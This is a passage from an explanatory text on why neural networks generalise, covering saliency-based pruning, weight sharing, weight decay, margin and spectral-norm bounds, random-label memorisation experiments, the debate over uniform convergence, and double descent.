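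Here u is the weight's value and h is the second derivative of the loss with respect to it. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum, where the slope is zero, that the loss is close to quadratic, and that the effects of deleting several weights add up. A weight of 0.1 with a second derivative of 50 has a saliency of 0.25, while a weight of 1 with a second derivative of 0.1 has a saliency of 0.05, so the smaller weight is the better one to keep. Computing every h takes about as much computation as the gradient.

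The procedure is to train the network, delete the weights with the lowest saliency, and repeat. Le Cun and colleagues tried it on a network that recognised digits from zip codes, with 2,578 adjustable parameters and about 9,300 training examples. The formula predicted the rise in training loss well for roughly the first 800 deletions. With retraining, they deleted about 1,500 parameters, 60% of the total, with almost no change in training or test error. This raised the number of training examples per parameter from 3.6 to 8.6. Most of the deleted parameters had evidently had little effect on the fit or the predictions, so the original count overstated the capacity the network was using.

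A larger network for the same task had about 10,000 parameters, and its saliencies showed that several large groups of them were expendable. Removing the second-to-last layer halved the number of parameters. The squared error rose tenfold on the training set but by only 50% on the test set, and the network misclassified fewer test digits.

The assumption that the effects of deleting weights add up can fail badly. Suppose the loss is (w₁ + w₂)²/2, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1. Each weight has a saliency of 1/2, so the formula predicts that deleting both raises the loss by 1, but the loss stays at 0 because the weights cancel. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, used all the second derivatives, including those for pairs of weights, and reported that the simpler method often removes the wrong weights.

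### Shared weights

Convolution is a way of sharing weights that suits images. A unit takes input from a small patch of the image, and copies of it with identical weights take input from every other patch. A 5 by 5 patch fits in 144 positions on a 16 by 16 image. With one unit per position, the network would need 144 × 26 = 3,744 weights, counting thresholds, if each unit had its own, but it needs only 26 if the units share them.

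Baum and Haussler's way of counting dichotomies shows how sharing weights affects the guarantee. For threshold units and m images, Sauer's lemma allows the 144 separate units at most (em/26)^3,744 combinations of outputs. The shared unit is one unit applied to 144m patches, so it allows at most (144em/26)²⁶. For 1,000 images, the natural logarithms of these bounds are about 17,400 and 250. The second grows only with the logarithm of the number of positions.

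This reduction is useful only if the restriction suits the problem. Suppose someone scrambles the pixels of every image in the same way. The convolutional network has as many weights as before, and its VC dimension is the same because scrambling only renames the inputs, so the bound on the generalisation gap is unchanged. But neighbouring pixels no longer belong to the same stroke, so small patches contain little useful information and the approximation error rises. The choice of restriction also matters in pruning. When Le Cun and colleagues deleted weights at random, the results were too bad to plot on the same scale as those from deleting the same number of weights by saliency.

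*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun et al., 1990) states that a network generalises well only if its architecture contains some prior knowledge of the problem, and that the designer should minimise the free parameters without reducing the network's computing power too much. The digit network that Le Cun's group later pruned had about 100,000 connections but only 2,578 parameters, so each parameter was shared by about 39 connections on average.

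### Weight decay and early stopping

Weight decay is the penalty on squared weights from the previous section, applied to a network. With strength λ, each step of gradient descent becomes

new weight = (1 − 2ηλ) × old weight − η × slope of the training loss

where η is the step size. The weight shrinks by a fixed proportion at every step unless the data push it back. Chauvin, in *Dynamic Behavior of Constrained Back-Propagation Networks*, found that penalties on complexity could prevent the loss of generalisation that comes from training too long. Anders Krogh and John Hertz gave the squared penalty its standard treatment in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*. According to *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), keeping weights small proved more effective than other ways of restricting networks and remains essential at today's scale. Modern training usually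 shrinks the weights in a separate step instead of through the loss.

Early stopping has a similar effect because weights usually start small and grow during training. In the earlier problem of estimating one number from four noisy measurements, a penalty with λ = 1 multiplied the unpenalised estimate by 0.8. If gradient descent starts at zero and closes a tenth of the remaining distance to the unpenalised estimate at each step, it has covered 1 − 0.9ᵗ of the total distance after t steps, which is 0.79 at step 15. Stopping there gives almost the same estimate as the penalty.

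When labels are noisy, training for too long inevitably opens a gap between the loss on the training examples and the loss on new ones. If σ² is the lowest loss that any rule can achieve on new examples, a network whose training loss falls to σ²/2 or less has a gap of at least σ²/2. *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) uses this fact to show that the gap can be guaranteed to vanish only if the training loss stays above some lower limit. A small gap does not ensure good prediction, since an untrained network also has almost no gap.

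### Margins in linear classifiers

The VC dimension cannot explain why small weights help. Halving the weights w of a linear unit does not change how it classifies any point, so their size matters only relative to the size of the outputs. If w has length 1 and the labels y are +1 or −1, the margin of an example is y(w·x), its distance from the boundary, with a negative sign if it is on the wrong side.

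Let all inputs lie within a distance R of the origin. How many points can the unit shatter if every point must have a margin of at least γ? For each choice of signs σ₁, …, σₘ, some w of length 1 must satisfy σᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ γ for all i. Adding these inequalities gives

mγ ≤ w·(σ₁x₁ + … + σₘxₘ) ≤ length of (σ₁x₁ + … + σₘxₘ)

If the signs are coin tosses, the squared length of this sum averages the sum of the squared lengths of the points, which is at most mR². Some choice of signs therefore gives a length of at most R√m. It follows that mγ ≤ R√m, and so

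m ≤ R²/γ²

The bound does not depend on the number of input dimensions. With R = 1 and γ = 0.1, the unit can shatter at most 100 points at this margin, whether the inputs have 784 coordinates or 784 million.

The same calculation bounds the Rademacher complexity of the unit's outputs by R/√m, which leads to a guarantee. For a γ chosen in advance, with confidence 1 − δ, every w of length 1 satisfies

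true error ≤ (share of training examples with margin below γ) + 2R/(γ√m) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2m))

Suppose R = 1 and the unit classifies 40,000 examples correctly, all with a margin of at least 0.1. The second term is then 10% and the third is 2% at 95% confidence, so the true error is at most 12%. This margin bound stays at 12% however many weights the unit has. The VC bound for a unit that fits 40,000 examples is 32% with 785 weights and passes 100% at about 3,300.

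The margin also separates real patterns from noise. If 40,000 inputs of length 1 are all at right angles to each other, a linear unit can fit any labels, including coin tosses, but the best margin it can reach is 1/√40,000 = 0.005. The second term is then 2, so the bound gives no guarantee, which is correct because the labels could be random.

Choosing γ involves the same trade-off as before. A larger margin lowers the second term but leaves more training examples short of that margin. The shares of training examples in the table are invented, and the bound there omits the confidence term.

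| Margin γ | Training examples below it | 2R/(γ√m) for m = 40,000 | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 10% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 5% | 9% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 2.5% | 22.5% |

Comparing four margins means dividing δ among them, as in structural risk minimisation, which raises the confidence term only from 2.0% to 2.4%.

### Bartlett's theorem for networks

Bartlett (1996), in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, extended the idea to networks of sigmoid units, which pass the weighted sum through a smooth, bounded function. The starting point was a puzzle about the VC bounds, since networks often performed well with far fewer training examples than weights. Let h(x) be the network's output, with its sign as the predicted label. With confidence 1 − δ, every network in the class satisfies

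true error < (share of training examples with the wrong sign or |h(x)| < γ) + √( (2/m) × (d ln(50em/d) log₂(1250m) + ln(4/δ)) )

The number d is the fat-shattering dimension at scale γ/16. It is the largest number of points on which the class can produce every dichotomy while keeping each output at least γ/16 above or below a reference level for that point. Suppose that the magnitudes of the weights into each unit sum to at most A, that no input coordinate exceeds B in magnitude, and that the network has n inputs and ℓ layers of units. Up to logarithmic factors, and with c a constant, d is then at most of order

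B² × (cA)^(ℓ(ℓ+1)) × log n / γ^(2ℓ)

The bound does not depend on the number of units or weights. For two layers it is B²A⁶ log n/γ⁴, so doubling the allowed weight size A multiplies it by 64, while adding a million hidden units leaves it unchanged.

The proof uses a few hidden units to approximate many units with small weights. Suppose that every hidden unit outputs a value between −1 and 1 and that the magnitudes of the output weights sum to 5. We pick k hidden units at random, with probabilities proportional to the magnitudes of their output weights, average their outputs using the signs of those weights, and multiply the average by 5. The expected squared difference between this result and the full network's weighted sum is at most 25/k. With 100 sampled units, the typical difference is 0.5 or less, however many units the full network has. Since every wide network with small weights is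 close to some narrow network, the proof can count narrow networks instead, and there are far fewer of them.

This does not contradict the result that no guarantee exists for a class of infinite VC dimension. Two-layer networks with unlimited units and bounded weights form such a class, but Bartlett's bound depends on how many examples the network classifies clearly, not just with the correct sign. If networks with small weights cannot clearly classify most examples from a source, the bound's first term is large and the bound gives no assurance.

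Training on squared error makes clear successes likely. If the average squared error is 0.01 and the targets are +1 and −1, at most 0.01/(1 − 0.5)² = 4% of the training examples can have an output with the wrong sign or a magnitude below 0.5. Bartlett concluded that the theorem supports weight decay and early stopping, which both aim at a small squared error with small weights. The theorem is of little use at practical sample sizes, because even if d were only 100, the second term would still be about 10% with ten million examples.

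### Margins in deep networks

Bartlett's bound grows very quickly with depth. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved one that suits modern deep networks better. The margin of an example is now the network's output for the correct class minus its largest output for any other class. For layer i, let sᵢ be the spectral norm of the weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input, and let bᵢ be the sum of the lengths of the weight vectors into the layer's units. For ReLU networks, the spectral complexity is

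C = (s₁ × s₂ × … × s_L) × ( (b₁/s₁)^(2/3) + … + (b_L/s_L)^(2/3) )^(3/2)

If no input is longer than R, the true error is at most the share of training examples with margin γ or less, plus a term of order

R × C × ln W / (γ√m)

where W is the largest number of units in any layer, plus a small term for confidence. The order hides constants and further logarithms. For a linear unit, C is simply the length of w, so the formula again contains R/(γ√m). A more general version measures each bᵢ from a reference matrix fixed in advance, which helps if trained weights stay close to a known starting point.

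Dividing the margin by the product of the spectral norms is essential. Doubling every weight in an L-layer ReLU network without thresholds multiplies its outputs, and so its margins, by 2ᴸ without changing any prediction. A bound that used the raw margin could therefore be made arbitrarily small by scaling up the weights. The product of spectral norms also grows by 2ᴸ, so the ratio does not change.

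Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky tested the ratio on AlexNet, a standard image network, without weight decay or other regularisation. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the spectral norms kept growing after the network had fitted all its training data, although the gap between test and training error had levelled off. Dividing by the margins removed this growth. With random labels, the normalised margins were clearly smaller, which matches the larger gap. The measure therefore varied with the difficulty of the task, even though the number of weights was the same.

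Such bounds can be too large to be useful. If eight layers can each stretch an input threefold, the product of their spectral norms is 3⁸ = 6,561. With 50,000 images of length 1, the bound contains 6,561/√50,000 ≈ 29 divided by the margin, before the other factors are included. Real inputs rarely line up with the most stretched direction in every layer, so real margins are far smaller than this product allows. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) notes that bounds based on weight norms are generally vacuous, meaning that they guarantee less than a trivial guess would, and that some are negatively correlated with actual generalisation.

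These bounds are too large partly because they measure weights from zero. Training usually moves the weights only a short way from their random starting values, often much less than the size of the weights themselves. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, proved a bound for two-layer networks that multiplies the distance each hidden unit has moved by the size of its output weight and sums the results. This part of the bound depends on the network's width only through a logarithm. They trained networks with up to 262,144 hidden units, or about 268 million weights, on 13,007 images to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, and their bound stayed below 1. The result covers shallow networks on easy tasks with two classes. For deep networks, *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) derives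 bounds that are exponentially tighter than those based on products of norms.

### What weight decay does to the gap

In the AlexNet experiments, weight decay had no visible effect on the normalised margins and little effect on the test error, although it should improve margins if small weights lead to a small generalisation gap. Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights, while the margin bound contains products of spectral norms.

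Recent theory has looked for its effect during training instead. Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks*, divide the space of inputs into cells, with one training example in each. The network's squared error on new inputs is then at most three times the sum of the following parts:

- the data error, which is how far each training label is from the truth in the rest of its cell
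- the optimisation error, which is how far the network is from the training labels
- the prediction variation, which is how much the network's output changes within a cell

Weight decay with a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of squared weights shrinks the bound on the prediction variation by a factor of 1 − 2ηλ at each step, down to a floor. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, 10,000 steps reduce the shrinking part to about 14% of its initial value. The floor depends on the slope of the training loss, on the penalised loss when the shrinking begins, and on how far the layers depart from simple scaling, where multiplying the weights multiplies the output by a fixed power. Wang and colleagues present their conclusions as qualitative. Reducing the variation also cannot remove noise from the labels, because a network with no variation within cells would repeat each training label, noisy or not, throughout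 its cell, much as the nearest-neighbour classifier does.

Experiments with language models suggest that the benefit of weight decay depends on how much fresh data there is. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compared billion-parameter models trained with and without it. When standard models, which predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, were trained once on 96 billion different tokens, weight decay brought no benefit. When they were trained 96 times on the same one billion tokens, removing it severely worsened their predictions on held-out text. The amount of training was the same, but the models had a chance to overfit only when the data was repeated. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger weight decay reduced overfitting in language models and made them improve more from later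 training on new tasks.

Too much weight decay does harm, just as too few weights do. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports a sweep of weight decay strengths on a small task. All ten networks eventually generalised at each strength from 0.1 to 1, three did at 2, and none did at 5 or at 0.01 and below. The best range depends on the task and the data. In *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026), a network trained on 80% of the cases in modular addition generalised without weight decay. The trade-off between fitting the data and limiting capacity thus persists in networks with more weights than examples, but the quantity to balance is the size of the weights relative to the margin, as the number of weights can be a misleading measure of capacity.

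## Networks that can memorise random labels and still generalise

A large network can represent far more rules than its training data can distinguish between, but training might reach only a small, well-behaved subset of them. The network's effective capacity would then be low, and the classical guarantees could apply to that subset. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* by training standard image networks on random labels.

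### Random labels and noise images

They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes, such as cats and ships, and cropped each photograph to 28 by 28 pixels with three colour channels. Their main network was a small version of Inception, a convolutional design, with about 1.65 million weights, or 33 for each training image. They trained each network twice with the same recipe, once on the true labels and once after replacing every training label with a random one, so a dog might be labelled "aeroplane" throughout training.

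The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, and training took longer by only a small constant factor. Their accuracy on test images was about 10%, the same as guessing. When trained on the true labels, they also fitted the training data almost perfectly, but predicted the labels of test images far better than chance.

| Network | Weights | Random labels fitted | Test accuracy with true labels, no regularisation | Test accuracy with true labels, weight decay |
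|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.8% | 86.0% |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 100% | 82.0% | 83.0% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.8% | 76.1% | 77.4% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.4% | 53.4% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 99.3% | 50.5% | 50.4% |

A fully connected network with three hidden layers has more weights than Inception and fits the training data equally well, yet its test accuracy is 33 percentage points lower. Neither the number of weights nor the training error explains that difference.

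Zhang and colleagues also scrambled the pixels of each image separately, and then replaced the images with random noise. The networks still reached zero training error, so the convolutional structure that suits photographs did not stop them from memorising noise. They began to fit the noise images sooner than the randomly labelled photographs, perhaps because noise images differ more from one another than photographs of the same class do. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of random labels. Andrew Gordon Wilson later reproduced the pattern with other kinds of model.

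In a further experiment, each CIFAR-10 label was replaced by a random one with a fixed probability. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, but their test error rose steadily towards 90%, the error of random guessing, as corruption increased. At intermediate levels, the networks therefore learned from the correct labels while memorising the wrong ones.

### The effect of regularisation

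Random cropping, which shows the network a slightly different part of each photograph every time, raised Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.8% to 89.3%. Weight decay alone added 0.3 points. On ImageNet, the larger Inception network reached 59.8% with no regularisation, where guessing would give 0.1%. Training on altered copies of the images raised this to 73.0%, and adding weight decay and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, raised it to 77.8%.

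Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation can improve generalisation but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. The evidence that it is not sufficient is strong, because the ImageNet network still fitted 91.2% of random labels with dropout and weight decay. One exception was AlexNet, which failed to fit random CIFAR-10 labels with weight decay. The claim that regularisation is not necessary depends on what counts as generalising. Without it, the ImageNet network reached 99.5% training accuracy but had a generalisation gap of about 40 points.

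Exact fitting also worked for linear models, which are much simpler. Zhang and colleagues fitted them to a very large set of features computed from the images, choosing the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the test error was 1.2%, and regularisation did not improve it. However, the size of the coefficients did not explain the results. When the researchers first processed the images with a standard filter, the error fell to 0.6%, although the length of the coefficient vector rose from about 220 to 390.

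### Fitting any n labels with 2n + d weights

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a small network can fit any labels at all. For any n different inputs with d coordinates each, a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can produce any list of n output values. The network has the form

c(z) = w₁ max(a·z − b₁, 0) + … + wₙ max(a·z − bₙ, 0)

The n hidden units share one vector a of d input weights, and each has its own threshold bⱼ and output weight wⱼ. The proof has three steps:

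1. Choose a so that the numbers xᵢ = a·zᵢ are all different, which is possible because the inputs are. Number the inputs so that x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ.
2. Place one threshold just before each of these numbers, so that b₁ < x₁ < b₂ < x₂ < … < bₙ < xₙ. Input i then activates only the first i hidden units.
3. Solve for the output weights in order. Only w₁ affects the output on the first input, so the first label determines it. The second label then determines w₂, and so on.

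In one example, the inputs are x = 1, 2 and 3, the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the labels are +1, −1 and +1. The first label requires 0.5w₁ = 1, so w₁ = 2. The second requires 1.5 × 2 + 0.5w₂ = −1, so w₂ = −8. The third requires 2.5 × 2 − 1.5 × 8 + 0.5w₃ = 1, so w₃ = 16.

For the 50,000 cropped photographs, n is 50,000 and d is 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352, so 102,352 weights are enough to fit any assignment of class numbers to the images. That is about a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception network. The theorem concerns only representational capacity, so it does not show that gradient descent would find weights that fit the labels. The experiments with random labels show that it can do so in real networks.

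### Why the classical guarantees do not apply

A network that can fit coin-toss labels perfectly has a Rademacher complexity close to 1, the maximum. One trial is almost enough to establish this, because changing one of 50,000 tosses changes the network's best match to the labels by at most 2/50,000. The chance that a single trial differs from the average by more than 0.02 is therefore below 0.01%. Zhang and colleagues used ten classes, but the same reasoning applies to two.

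The VC dimension also exceeds the sample size. On any finite set of inputs, two ReLU units can reproduce the output of one threshold unit, so the fully connected network with 512 hidden units can label those inputs in any way that a network with 256 threshold units can. Baum and Haussler's lower bound on the VC dimension of the threshold network is 256 × 2,352, or about 602,000, which is twelve times the number of training images.

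Improving the constants in these bounds would not fix them. A guarantee that holds for every source of examples must also hold for photographs with random labels, where Inception's training error was 0% and its true error was 90%. Any such guarantee for Inception at 50,000 examples must therefore allow a gap of at least 90 points between training and true error, although the gap with the true labels was only 14 points. Uniform stability, which limits how much replacing one training example can change a learner's predictions, has the same problem. It depends only on the training algorithm, so it has the same value for true and random labels.

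The experiment is consistent with the theorems, which guarantee a small gap when capacity is low relative to the sample. These networks do not meet that condition, and on random labels the gap was very large. The 2017 paper stated that its observations "rule out all of VC-dimension, Rademacher complexity, and uniform stability" as explanations of why the best networks generalise. The 2021 republication, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, refers instead to "several standard generalization bounds". The later wording is more accurate, because a bound that uses more information about the data or the trained network could still succeed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that VC theory is not wrong but does not by itself explain why large networks generalise on natural data.

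The experiment also does not show that capacity never hurts. The networks that fitted partly random labels had enough capacity to memorise every wrong one, and their test error rose with the share of wrong labels. Some of that increase comes from having fewer correct labels. The effect of memorising can't be separated out from the test errors alone, but it can be by following the networks during training.

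### Patterns before noise

Arpit and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 after replacing 20% to 80% of the training examples with noisy ones. When the noise was in the labels, accuracy on clean held-out images peaked before the network fitted most of the training set, then fell as it fitted the remaining labels. The networks first learned patterns that many examples share and later memorised the exceptions. Stopping at the peak would have given better predictions than an exact fit.

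They also looked for the same difference by training a network for a single pass through the data from 100 different random starts and recording how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, the network got some examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. With noise images, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce. Some real examples evidently fit a common pattern better than others, whereas they would all be about equally hard for a learner that stored each example separately.

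In another test, Arpit and colleagues measured the complexity of the learned rule as the share of held-out images whose predicted class could be changed by altering the pixels by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 255. This share grew during training, was higher for networks trained on noise than for those trained on real data, and rose sharply when a network moved from fitting real examples to fitting wrong labels.

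When the MNIST training set contained noise examples, larger networks had the best held-out accuracy, but a smaller network was enough without those examples. The researchers suggested that a larger network can fit noise without disturbing what it has learned from the real data. On CIFAR-10 with random labels, however, they found no relation between capacity and held-out accuracy.

Strong dropout also made networks much worse at fitting random labels but barely changed their accuracy on real ones. Explicit regularisation can therefore slow memorisation, though networks may generalise without it. *Detecting Learning vs Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) used a different test to confirm that dropout reduces memorisation and that networks can memorise without losing the ability to learn.

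Linear regression helps explain why gradient descent learns common patterns before noise. Each step multiplies the remaining error along a direction in the data by 1 − ηs, where η is the step size and s is the variance of the inputs in that direction. With η = 0.05, the error along a direction of variance 10 halves at each step, leaving 0.1% after ten steps, while 95% remains along a direction of variance 0.1. Patterns common to many inputs tend to lie in directions of high variance, while label noise spreads over all directions, so gradient descent takes much longer to fit most of the noise. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) describes a similar result for networks of several linear layers, which learn the strongest relations between inputs and outputs first and memorise noise late. In deep nonlinear networks, *Memorization in deep learning*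 (2024) reports evidence that the last few layers do most of the memorising, while earlier layers learn features that label noise hardly affects.

### Bounds that grow with more data

These findings suggested applying uniform convergence more narrowly. A bound need not cover every rule a network can represent, because training on natural data might return only rules with small weights or large margins. The margin bounds in the previous section take this approach. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) presented evidence that this approach may also fail.

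Nagarajan and Kolter trained fully connected networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on growing numbers of MNIST digits, updating the weights after every example and stopping when the network classified 99% of the training digits correctly by a margin of at least 10. With m examples, the test error fell roughly as 1/m^0.43, but the spectral-norm bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, and a similar one, grew at least as fast as m^0.68. With 16 times as much data, the test error would fall to less than a third of its value, while the bounds would become at least 6.6 times as large. The bounds grew because the weights moved further from their starting values when there was more data. The bounds behaved better when each update used a larger batch of examples, but with single-example updates they rose while the error fell, so they do not explain the improvement.

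### Why even the rules that training finds can defeat uniform convergence

Nagarajan and Kolter then asked how small a uniform convergence bound could be if it covered only the rules that training returns. To define the tightest such bound, they took a set of typical training sets with total probability at least 1 − δ and collected the rules that the learner returns on them. The bound is the largest difference between true error and training error over all pairs of a collected rule and a typical training set, including pairs in which the learner would have returned a different rule on that set. Dropping any more rules would leave some typical training sets without a guarantee.

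The main example is a linear classifier trained on m examples. Each input has a short signal part, 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m, and a noise part with D coordinates, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 32/D. The learner starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step, which adds y times each training input to the weights. The signal weights become 2mu, which points in the right direction, and the noise weights become the sum of the training inputs' noise parts, each multiplied by its label.

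With D = 1,024m, the classifier's output multiplied by the correct label has these typical values.

| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | 4, give or take 1 |
| Training input | 4 | 32, give or take 1 | 36, give or take 1 |
| Training input with its noise part reversed | 4 | −32, give or take 1 | −28, give or take 1 |

A new input's noise part is almost at right angles to all the stored ones, so it hardly affects the output. The classifier is wrong only when the noise falls at least four standard deviations below its average, which happens for about 0.003% of new inputs. It also fits every training example, but if we reverse the noise part of every training input and keep the labels, it gets all the altered inputs wrong.

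The reversed training set is exactly as likely as the original, because the noise distribution is symmetric. If δ is at most 1/4, a random training set and its reversal both belong to the collection of typical sets with probability at least 1/2, so the collection must contain some training set together with its reversal. The rule learned from the original has a true error near 0 but an error of 1 on the reversal, so even the tightest bound is close to 1. Each rule fails badly on only a tiny share of possible training sets, but those sets differ from rule to rule, and the definition requires the same exclusions for every rule.

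The margin bound from the previous section also fails here. The weight vector has length about 6√m, so the training margin after dividing by this length is about 6/√m. The inputs have length about 5.7, so the term 2R/(γ√m) is about 1.9 however many examples there are.

A trained neural network gave the same result. Nagarajan and Kolter drew points in 1,000 dimensions from two spheres with radii 1 and 1.1, labelled them by sphere, and trained a two-layer ReLU network with about 100,000 hidden units on 4,000 to 65,000 of them. The test error fell roughly as 1/√m. They then moved every training point to the nearest point on the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label, producing a data set as likely as the original. The network misclassified all of it. Its boundary was accurate almost everywhere but bent around each training point. They conjectured that deep networks generally learn a rule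 that is simple on a large scale but has small irregularities near the training data, which make uniform convergence fail without making predictions worse.

The linear result is a theorem, while the neural network example depends on an experiment and the claim about deep networks in general is a conjecture. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledged that the theorem does not cover training with explicit regularisation such as weight decay, and that it applies only to two-sided bounds, which limit how far training error can lie from true error in either direction. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) overstates the result by reporting a proof that every uniform bound over a set of rules fixed in advance must be vacuous in deep learning.

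The result is also compatible with the theorem that learning from every source requires uniform convergence. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that the theorem concerns what a class of rules guarantees for all sources, whereas the puzzle concerns one algorithm on one source.

### Two replies

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accepted that uniform convergence can fail for the rule h that training returns, and applied it to a substitute rule q that behaves similarly. The generalisation gap of h splits into three parts:

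gap of h = [true error(h) − true error(q)] + [gap of q] + [training error(q) − training error(h)]

Uniform convergence needs to control only the middle part, and other methods can bound the rest.

In one of their examples, inputs are strings of bits, and reversing every bit of an input also reverses its label. A learner classifies everything correctly except the reversals of its training inputs. With 1,000 training examples and 40 bits, it misclassifies at most 1,000 of about 1.1 trillion inputs. But it misclassifies the whole reversed training set, so the tightest uniform convergence bound is again close to 1. The substitute rule replaces the first 20 bits of each training input with new random bits for every prediction, so it misclassifies the reversal of a training input only about once in a million predictions. Uniform convergence holds for such substitutes, and the resulting theorem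 limits the original learner's expected generalisation gap to about 0.7%.

With this method, uniform convergence can still serve as one step of a proof, but the proof also needs a suitable substitute for the trained rule and a separate argument that the two are similar. Negrea and colleagues described their approach as dividing the explanation into a part that uniform convergence supplies and a part that it does not. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, the obvious substitute sets the noise weights to zero. A guarantee for this substitute is easy to prove, but it does not by itself explain why the original classifier also predicts well.

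Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020) used a different kind of uniform convergence in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*. They studied linear regression with a few useful features and a huge number of junk features, each with a tiny variance. The minimum-norm solution uses the junk features to fit noisy labels exactly, but these features barely affect its predictions on new inputs. As the amount of data grows, the solution's error tends to the noise variance σ², the lowest possible error, so this is a case of benign overfitting.

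They first proved that the usual approach fails here too. If we reverse the signs of the junk features in a training set, the rule learned from the reversed set misses each original label by twice the noise in that label. Its squared error on the original set is therefore about 4σ², while its true error is about σ², so a two-sided bound must allow a gap of at least 3σ². However, this gap is harmless, because the rule does better on new data than on the original training set.

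Zhou and colleagues therefore considered only rules that fit the training data at hand exactly, which excludes the troublesome rules. This form of uniform convergence is old, since the earliest PAC guarantees also covered only rules that fit all the examples. Zhou and colleagues proved that if a rule fits the data exactly and its weight vector is at most α times as long as the minimum-norm solution, its true error tends to at most α²σ². For weights 10% longer than the minimum, this bound is 1.21σ². An exact fit or small weights alone would not be enough. The proof covers linear regression with normally distributed data in the limit of infinitely many junk features. It needs exact constants, which are much harder to obtain for deep networks.

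### The dispute in 2026

The replies show that Nagarajan and Kolter's examples do not rule out every use of uniform convergence, but neither reply gives a useful guarantee for a practical deep network. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, cite results on both sides and conclude that it "remains unclear after much investigation" whether uniform convergence explanations apply to practical networks. Sutherland also co-wrote the regression result. They add that a uniform convergence bound would explain only why a network's training error is close to its true error, not why one class of rules can fit so many different real problems well.

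The main alternative, stability, has its own difficulties. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that standard stability arguments need a global limit on how sharply the loss can change, and neural networks do not provide one. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) observes that no theorem yet separates cases where stability explains good predictions from cases where it cannot.

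Many researchers instead appeal to a preference for simple rules among those that fit the data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object that the classical theorems do not support this explanation. Those theorems connect good generalisation to the simplicity of a whole class of rules, fixed in advance. The newer accounts rely on a property of the single rule that training returns, such as small weights or a short description, and they argue that no theorem connects that property to generalisation in the same way. On their view, the claim that simple rules predict well is therefore a substantive assumption about the world and needs its own defence.

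## Test error that rises and then falls as models grow

Zhang and colleagues' networks could all fit their training data exactly, whereas the classical U-shaped curve comes from smaller models. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019) measured test error across both ranges, from models far too small to fit the data to models far larger than an exact fit requires. As model size increased, the error fell, rose to a peak and then fell again, a pattern they named double descent. The peak came at the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can first fit its training data exactly.

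### Peaks at 10,000 features and 40,000 weights

In their first experiment, Belkin and colleagues trained a model built from random features on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. Each feature is a wave across the space of images with a random direction and frequency. Training leaves the features fixed and uses least squares to choose the coefficients that combine them into a prediction. When there are more features than examples, many choices of coefficients fit the digits exactly. They used the minimum-norm solution, whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares.

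The test error followed the U-shape at first, then climbed to a peak at 10,000 features, one per example. At that size the model could not classify new digits. With more features the error fell again and ended below the lowest point of the U. A kernel machine, which corresponds to infinitely many such features, predicted better than any of the finite models. The size of the coefficients also peaked at 10,000 features and then fell steadily.

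In the second experiment, a network with one hidden layer learned from 4,000 digits, and gradient descent adjusted all of its weights. The network had ten outputs, and training pushed the output for the right class towards 1 and the others towards 0. An exact fit must satisfy 4,000 × 10 = 40,000 conditions. Test error peaked when the network had about 40,000 weights, which corresponds to about 50 hidden units.

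By the same count, fitting ImageNet's million images in a thousand classes would take about a billion weights. Belkin and colleagues therefore thought the classical curve might describe many ImageNet networks better. But the count is for fitting every output value. A network can rank the right class first with far fewer weights, as Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet network did for almost all of its training images.

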